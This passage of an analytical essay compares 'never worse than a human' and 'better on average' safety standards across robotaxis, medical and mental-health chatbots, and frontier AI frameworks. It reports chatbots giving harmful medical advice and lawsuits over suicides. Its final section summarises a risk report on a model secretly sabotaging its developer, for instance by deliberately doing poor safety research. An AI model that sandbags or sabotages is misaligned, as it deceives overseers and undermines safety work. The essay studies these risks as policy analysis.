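The demands may also be within reach. For injuries, respondents in South Korea wanted self-driving cars to be 4 times as safe as human-driven ones, and respondents in China wanted them to be 2.4 times as safe. Waymo's cars are about 5.6 times as safe as average drivers by the company's benchmark, but only 2.2 times as safe by the regional rate from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Whether these respondents would consider the cars safe enough therefore depends on which benchmark they believe.

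### The danger of promising too much

Strong public reactions to single failures might tempt a company to promise that there won't be any, though *Automated vehicles*, the UK government's consultation, calls it unrealistic to expect no collisions. In the worked example, the claim that the AI never does worse than a person becomes false at the first of the 80 negative flips, and each of the other 79 is further evidence that the company misled people. If the company had claimed only that the AI makes fewer errors than people, that would still be true after all 80.

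Even a promise about averages can backfire if it is too ambitious. Shariff and colleagues criticise the common claim that driverless cars will prevent 90% to 94% of road deaths. This claim assumes that removing human drivers would prevent every crash involving human error, and that the cars would not cause new kinds of crash. They argue that such promises make each death look like a betrayal, and that the industry may be wrong to emphasise safety so much. They infer this from the experiments on airbags and other products, and did not test it on driverless cars.

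The British evidence suggests the opposite. In a DG Cities survey from February 2025, the share of people who would support widespread use of automated vehicles almost doubled if the vehicles cut deaths and serious injuries by 10% instead of leaving them unchanged. Messages about the vehicles' safety features also worked better than messages about human error, according to *Automated vehicles*. These findings are compatible with the earlier evidence if modest claims attract support and exaggerated ones lead to disappointment. But the surveys measured support before any failure, so they can't show how much would remain after one.

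### Cruise in October 2023

The best-known collapse of trust in a robotaxi company began with a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and then drove away. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, which General Motors owned. The car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

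A careful driver would probably have stayed put after the impact, so the dragging was the part of the crash that looked most like a negative flip. It was also the part Cruise failed to disclose properly.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 October 2023 | Cruise met regulators and city officials. Its staff played or tried to play a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging. |
| 24 October | California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. |
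| 26 October | Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country. |
| November | Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a crash, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. |
| January 2024 | Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise had hired, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It did not find that staff had set out to deceive them. |
| November 2024 | Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. |
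| December 2024 | General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. |

Cruise changed its software within weeks but never resumed its driverless taxi service. The case suggests that concealing a failure can damage trust in a company more than the failure itself, because regulators who can't rely on its account of one crash have reason to doubt its other safety claims.

Other factors make this an imperfect test, however. The California regulator also gave safety as a reason for the suspension, and it had already made Cruise halve its San Francisco fleet that August after a collision with a fire engine. General Motors also cited the cost of the business and growing competition when it withdrew. Waymo has kept operating through several recalls, but its cars also have a much stronger published safety record.

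### Do averages or incident reports sustain trust?

Participants in the British workshops put most trust in independent certification and audits and in data on real-world safety, and they distrusted information that came directly from manufacturers. They also wanted videos, simulations and case studies. Some said they might not look at all of the data, but having it available made them more trusting. They described good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, and mostly knew little about collision rates. A company that publishes only an average is therefore giving them information that few would think to ask for.

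*Automated vehicles* summarises similar points from organisations and individuals who responded to an earlier government call for evidence. One respondent proposed a national database of incidents and near misses. Another wanted the government to acknowledge openly that early deployment might increase collisions. Several wanted companies to report every incident, partly because they feared companies might otherwise leave out minor ones.

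These are opinions about what would build trust, and none of the studies tracked how trust changes as people read incident reports over months or years. The experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that frequent visible errors could lower trust even when the system does better on average. But a company can't keep crashes on public streets secret for long, and the Cruise case shows that trying can harm the company. An independent body should publish the averages and the incidents together, and explain what caused each serious failure and whether the company has fixed the problem.

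### What negligence and product liability ask

Under negligence law, people are liable for injuries they cause by failing to take reasonable care in a particular event, so a good driving record is no defence. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that "careful and competent" is already the benchmark in Britain for judging whether a person is driving safely.

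Product liability concerns the product and the company that made it. In many American states, a person who claims that a design is defective must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A court can then consider how the design performs across a whole fleet, including the crashes it prevents. But the court compares the design with a better design, not with a human driver. A fleet that crashes 80% less often than human drivers could still have a defective design if a cheap software change would have prevented the crash in question. This part of the law resembles ALARP more than the aggregate-benefit standard.

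### Should courts judge the fleet or the driver?

In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, proposed judging the fleet as a whole. Cars with the same software drive the same way, so he argues that whether one of them drove reasonably depends on the design of the software they share. He would count that design as reasonably safe if testing before sale showed the cars to be at least twice as safe as conventional ones. A manufacturer would still be liable for malfunctions and for failing to warn buyers about the remaining risk.

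This proposal would give companies a clear target and discourage lawsuits that delay safer cars. But someone injured by software that worked as intended might get nothing from the manufacturer, even if any careful driver would have avoided the crash. The proposal also allows companies to excuse a recurring fault by citing the net figure, which is Koopman and Widen's main criticism of safety cases based on averages.

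Koopman and Widen propose holding the computer driver to a human driver's duty of care and making the manufacturer responsible for any breach. A court would ask whether a person who drove the same way would have been negligent. If so, the manufacturer would pay, whatever the fleet's overall safety record. An injured pedestrian would not need to find a flaw in the software or propose a better design, either of which can require expensive experts. This matters most for smaller injuries, where the cost of a product liability case could exceed the compensation.

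Their rule also has gaps. Because it holds computers to a human standard, it would not require a computer to avoid a crash that no human could, even if the computer could avoid it by, for example, seeing in several directions at once. Some software failures also have no close human equivalent, but a court can often judge the resulting behaviour without understanding the cause. For example, it can decide that a careful driver would have stopped for a cyclist without knowing why the car failed to detect the cyclist.

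Although this rule applies to one case at a time, it isn't case-by-case dominance, because it determines who pays after a crash, not whether the fleet may drive. Suppose the errors in the worked example are all negligent crashes with the same cost. Human drivers and their insurers would pay for 300 crashes, while the company would pay for 200, including the 80 that people would have avoided. The company would still pay a third less, and the victims of its fleet's crashes would receive compensation.

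That advantage disappears if juries award more than 1.5 times as much per crash against a company as against a human driver, which they might well do. In another of Koehler and Gershoff's experiments, which Shariff and colleagues describe, people awarded fire victims higher punitive damages when a smoke alarm caused the fire than when a refrigerator did. Punitive damages are meant to punish the defendant, not to cover the victim's losses.

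In August 2025, a Miami jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla one-third responsible for the death of a 22-year-old woman and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot had looked away to find his phone when the car went through a junction and killed her. Because Autopilot requires a person to supervise it, the verdict is only an indirect guide to cases about driverless cars.

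Recent laws also address single events. A California statute passed in 2024 has allowed police, since July 2026, to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. If an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

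Britain is combining the two approaches. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets aims for the safety of automated vehicles as a whole, but *Automated vehicles* suggests that the government could also use its list of careful and competent behaviours to assess a particular collision and decide on sanctions. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false safety information, with heavier penalties if someone is killed or seriously injured as a result.

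## How do the standards apply to chatbots and other general-purpose models?

Neither standard is easy to apply to a system with no fixed task. People ask chatbots about rashes, tax returns and grief, so there is no single practice to compare a chatbot with and no complete list of cases to test. Case-by-case dominance would block the release of almost every general-purpose model, because someone will always get a worse answer than they would have found elsewhere. The aggregate-benefit standard works for common outcomes, such as errors in a clinic, but gives little guidance about rare disasters that could outweigh all the ordinary benefits. Developers and regulators therefore judge the most severe risks separately, one hazard at a time.

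Benefits and harms also differ in kind. Any total that includes both hours of office work saved and deaths has to weight one against the other, and there is no agreed way to do that.

### Health advice against different baselines

Suppose someone with a sudden, severe headache asks a chatbot what to do. Without the chatbot, they might have called a doctor, searched the web or done nothing. An answer that doesn't tell them to seek urgent care is much worse than a doctor's advice, but it may be no worse than doing nothing.

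*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) compares the risk of severe harm from AI medical advice with the risk from doing nothing. Its test uses 100 questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, altered to protect the patients. A panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug, by how far the benefit outweighed the harm. Twenty language models and four specialised clinical tools then wrote advice for each case. The advice contained an error that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so every system did better in aggregate than doing nothing.

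More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. If the patient would otherwise have had no help, an omission leaves them no worse off, and only a harmful recommendation can be a negative flip. If the patient would otherwise have seen a specialist who ordered the test, the omission is a negative flip too. Omissions can also harm patients through false reassurance, since a patient who cancels an appointment because of an incomplete answer is worse off than one who never asked.

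Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 American doctors who were not specialists in the cases. Each wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional references, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two with any tools they liked. Access to AI raised their scores, but they still scored below the best models working alone, partly because they left out good suggestions. If they had added every suggestion from GPT-5.4 to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the model alone. Doctors and the model therefore caught different things, so replacing either with the other would lose some good suggestions. The study compared average scores, so it doesn't show how many patients would be worse off. No patient acted on the advice, so all the harm is potential.

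For members of the public, a better baseline is whatever they already use at home. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to assess a medical scenario using either one of three chatbots or any other method. The models on their own named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but people using them did so less than 34.5% of the time. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the group using other methods. About 43% of all participants chose the right course of action, with no significant difference between the groups. The chatbots therefore brought no aggregate benefit on these measures, though the study tested older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.

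Bean and colleagues mostly analysed averages, but they also read transcripts and found two people who had described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Sorting cases into types, as regulators do for driving, would not reveal this inconsistency, because both messages belong to the same type.

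### Three studies in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult to check clinicians' work during visits. The tool sends the clinician's notes to GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. The clinicians still make every decision, so the tool can be compared with a clear baseline, the same kind of clinician working without it.

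Three studies examined the tool. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed records from 2024, when clinicians used an early version. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without a later version. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reported a later randomised trial.

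| Study | Size | Average result | Harm in single cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record review | 1,469 records | No comparison group | Harmful advice in 115 records, 67 of which kept it in the final notes; existing risk fully removed in 118 |
| Comparison of clinicians | 39,849 visits | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | 12 safety reports, none of which found that the advice caused harm |
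| Randomised trial | 9,691 patients | Treatment failed for 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without | 42 of 1,000 red alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate; 33 deaths or hospital stays, none linked to the tool |

Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in the comparison. Physicians who did not know which group a visit belonged to rated a sample of 5,666 visits. The tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in about one in 14. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group reported no improvement, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study and helped to analyse it.

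Penda also ran the tool silently for clinicians who could not see its alerts. When something went wrong, reviewers could check what the tool would have flagged. In three of the five safety reports from this group, following a hidden alert might have prevented the lapse. One of these patients was a young adult with chest pain who died. This is about as close as live care can come to showing how the same patient would fare with and without the tool, though the reviewers still had to guess whether the clinician would have followed the alert. They also saw only reported failures, of which there were 12 in nearly 40,000 visits.

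The randomised trial measured what happened to patients within 14 days. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower. The 95% interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not establish a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues warn that it did not establish equal safety either, because it was too small to detect rare harms and they had not set a non-inferiority margin. Detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients. Applying the bounds on the fraction negatively affected to the raw rates puts the share of patients made worse off anywhere from almost none to 22 per 1,000.

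The record review is the most informative about individual cases because it counted both the risks the tool removed and the risks it added. If the 67 harmful suggestions in the final notes would not have been there without the tool, it removed 118 risks and added 67, a net reduction of 51 if all the risks were equally serious. The added risks would outweigh the removed ones if each added risk counted for more than about 1.8 removed ones. Penda's own audit of 100 cases in 2024 had found no unsafe advice. If the true rate was the 7.8% found in the record review, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would be less than 1 in 1,000. The two sets of reviewers therefore probably applied different standards or looked at different kinds of cases.

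Some individual benefits are easier to recognise. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard a murmur in an infant's heart and credits the tool with helping her act on it. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. The officer said she would have missed it on any other day, so this is probably a positive flip, although that judgement rests on her own account of what she would have done.

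Watching every case can catch harms that averages hide, but it doesn't show whether a system does better than the alternative. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports on a study in which physicians followed every conversation. They never found one unsafe enough to stop, but in up to six they stepped in with a correction or an addition. Because all the patients used the chatbot, the results can't show whether a nurse or a form would have served them better. No stops in 98 conversations is also consistent with a true rate of safety stops of up to 3%.

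### Mental-health conversations

Mental health is harder to assess because the worst outcomes are rare, many users were already unwell, and nobody knows who they would have talked to instead. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of crisis in a given week.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Per million users |
|---|---|---|
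| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,500 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,500 |

The groups overlap, and the figures count people who may be at risk, not people whom ChatGPT has harmed. The figures are uncertain because a detector for something rare produces many false alarms. Suppose 1,500 of a million users are planning suicide, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly.

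OpenAI says that an update to GPT-5 cut responses that fell short of its guidelines by 65% to 80% in these areas. On a deliberately difficult test about suicide and self-harm, the share of acceptable responses rose from 77% to 91%. This is an aggregate improvement by the company's own measure, but OpenAI did not report how many conversations the new version handled badly that the older one had handled well. Its experts also agreed on what counted as a good response only 71% to 77% of the time.

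Lawsuits begin from individual cases. In December, Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that a father's claim over the death of his 15-year-old son was one of 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's claim that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. Other suits concern health advice. Bowen Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT helped her stop taking her epilepsy medication before she died, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), which notes that no court has tested the claim. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also sued in October.

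A court can decide whether a chatbot contributed to a particular death, but it can't determine from such cases whether chatbots have raised or lowered the total number of suicides. People who are alive thanks to a chatbot don't appear in court records, and some may not know that the chatbot made a difference.

Trials can measure milder benefits. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a trial in which adults who used a generative AI chatbot improved more than people on a waiting list. The trial didn't compare the chatbot with a therapist or a friend, and an average improvement doesn't rule out serious harm to a few users. A trial of suicide deaths would need more than 10 million people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 10% change within a year, assuming that 14 in 100,000 people die by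 suicide each year, roughly the American rate.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, an older model with a warm and often flattering style. After protests, it restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026.

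By OpenAI's measures, the replacement was better. Experts who compared the models' responses to difficult mental-health conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Yet some users experienced the change as a loss. One wrote that other models could say "I love you" but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it" (Fortune, 2026). In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that some users had preferred GPT-4o and needed time to move their creative work to another model.

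Only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, which Fortune estimated at perhaps 100,000 people. More people had probably valued it, since only subscribers could still choose it. Under the aggregate-benefit standard, a small group's preference could not outweigh safer responses for everyone else, whereas case-by-case dominance would have blocked the withdrawal if even one user was worse off.

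The case is difficult because people disagree about which outcomes are harms. OpenAI treats strong emotional reliance as a problem and trained GPT-5 to discourage it, but some users valued that closeness most. Doctors can later discover that they misread a mammogram, but no later test will show whether losing an AI companion was bad for someone. Keeping both models available, as OpenAI did for six months, avoids imposing that loss but leaves the people most attached to the older model exposed to whatever risks it carries.

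### Why almost no general release could satisfy dominance

If one chatbot answer in a million left someone worse off than their next-best source would have, a service that gave a billion answers would produce 1,000 negative flips and fail the case-by-case standard. Search engines and encyclopaedias would fail it too. A developer can keep a robotaxi out of fog, but can't list every question that people might ask a chatbot and remove the ones it answers worse than the alternatives.

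Safeguards create negative flips too. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens may stop an attacker, but it will also block some students and nurses who have good reasons to ask. Case-by-case dominance would rule out releasing the model without the filter, because someone might misuse it. It would also rule out adding the filter to a model already in use, because some people would lose help they had before.

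### Why averages are a poor guide to disasters

The aggregate-benefit standard has a different problem. Suppose ordinary use of a model saves 1,000 lives a year, but the model also creates a small chance of an attack that would kill 10 million people.

| Yearly chance of the attack | Expected deaths a year | Net effect on lives | Chance of ten years without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 900 saved | 99.99% |
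| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | None | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 lost | 99% |

The right decision depends entirely on the first column, but ten years without an attack are almost certain in every row. Showing from experience alone that the yearly chance is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attack-free years. The standard is still coherent, because expected harm includes rare events. But a good record of ordinary use provides almost no evidence about those events.

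### Capability thresholds and marginal risk

Developers ask what a model can do before they ask how often it does harm. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It set capability thresholds for particular hazards. A model reached the "High" threshold for biology if it could meaningfully help people with basic training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI could release such a model only with safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

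In the terms used for driving, this is a test for each type of situation, so better tax advice can't make up for more help with weapons. Benefits still matter when a company decides how strict its safeguards should be, since stricter filters block more legitimate requests.

The comparison is usually with what people could do anyway. Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with the model and the risk without it:

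marginal risk = risk with the model − risk with existing tools.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued for this approach because some studies had shown that a model could supply dangerous information but had not checked whether a web search could too. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its definition of catastrophic risk similarly excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

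The weakness of marginal risk is that its baseline of "existing tools" can come to include last year's models. If every developer adds only a little risk to what its competitors have already released, each step looks acceptable while the total risk grows, as in bio-creep. OpenAI's biology threshold avoided this by using the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. But the same framework partly restored the moving baseline by allowing the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI had to disclose the change publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

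### The EU code of practice

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, lists four hazards that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

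For each hazard, the developer defines measurable tiers of risk, based at least partly on what the model can do, and explains when the risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that work less well than expected. It must then judge each risk and the overall risk, and may go ahead only if it finds all of them acceptable. Otherwise it must act, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it.

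The code sets no limit on how likely a disaster may be. Each company proposes its own criteria, so two companies could both comply while accepting different levels of risk. UN rules give carmakers similar freedom to define a careful driver, but the AI companies' criteria are harder to check because nobody has a record of how often ordinary people cause biological disasters with a given tool.

The code also allows a lighter assessment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Among other things, the developer must show that the new model scores at most negligibly higher on relevant tests of dangerous capabilities. This is a "no worse" standard applied to tests instead of people. It is practical because the list of tests is short, but it protects only against dangers that the tests can detect.

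### A safety case for a frontier model

Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is one of the few published arguments of this kind about a specific model, Claude Opus 4. It is structured like a safety case but addresses only the risk that the model could secretly act against its developer or users and so contribute to a later catastrophe.

Anthropic combined evidence that the model had no consistent dangerous goals with evidence about the limits of its abilities and the company's monitoring. It then examined specific ways sabotage could happen, such as the model deliberately doing poor work on safety research. It concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, though not with every argument.

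Anthropic's main claim was that one kind of severe risk from Claude Opus 4 was low enough to accept. It did not argue that the model met either standard, by never being worse than a human employee or by having benefits that exceeded its harms. Anthropic expressed its conclusion in words rather than numbers, so a reader can't tell which row of the table of disasters it corresponds to. The argument also relied partly on what Claude Opus 4 was unable to do, and a developer can't reuse that part for a more capable model. The report came out months after the model's release, too late to inform the decision to deploy it.
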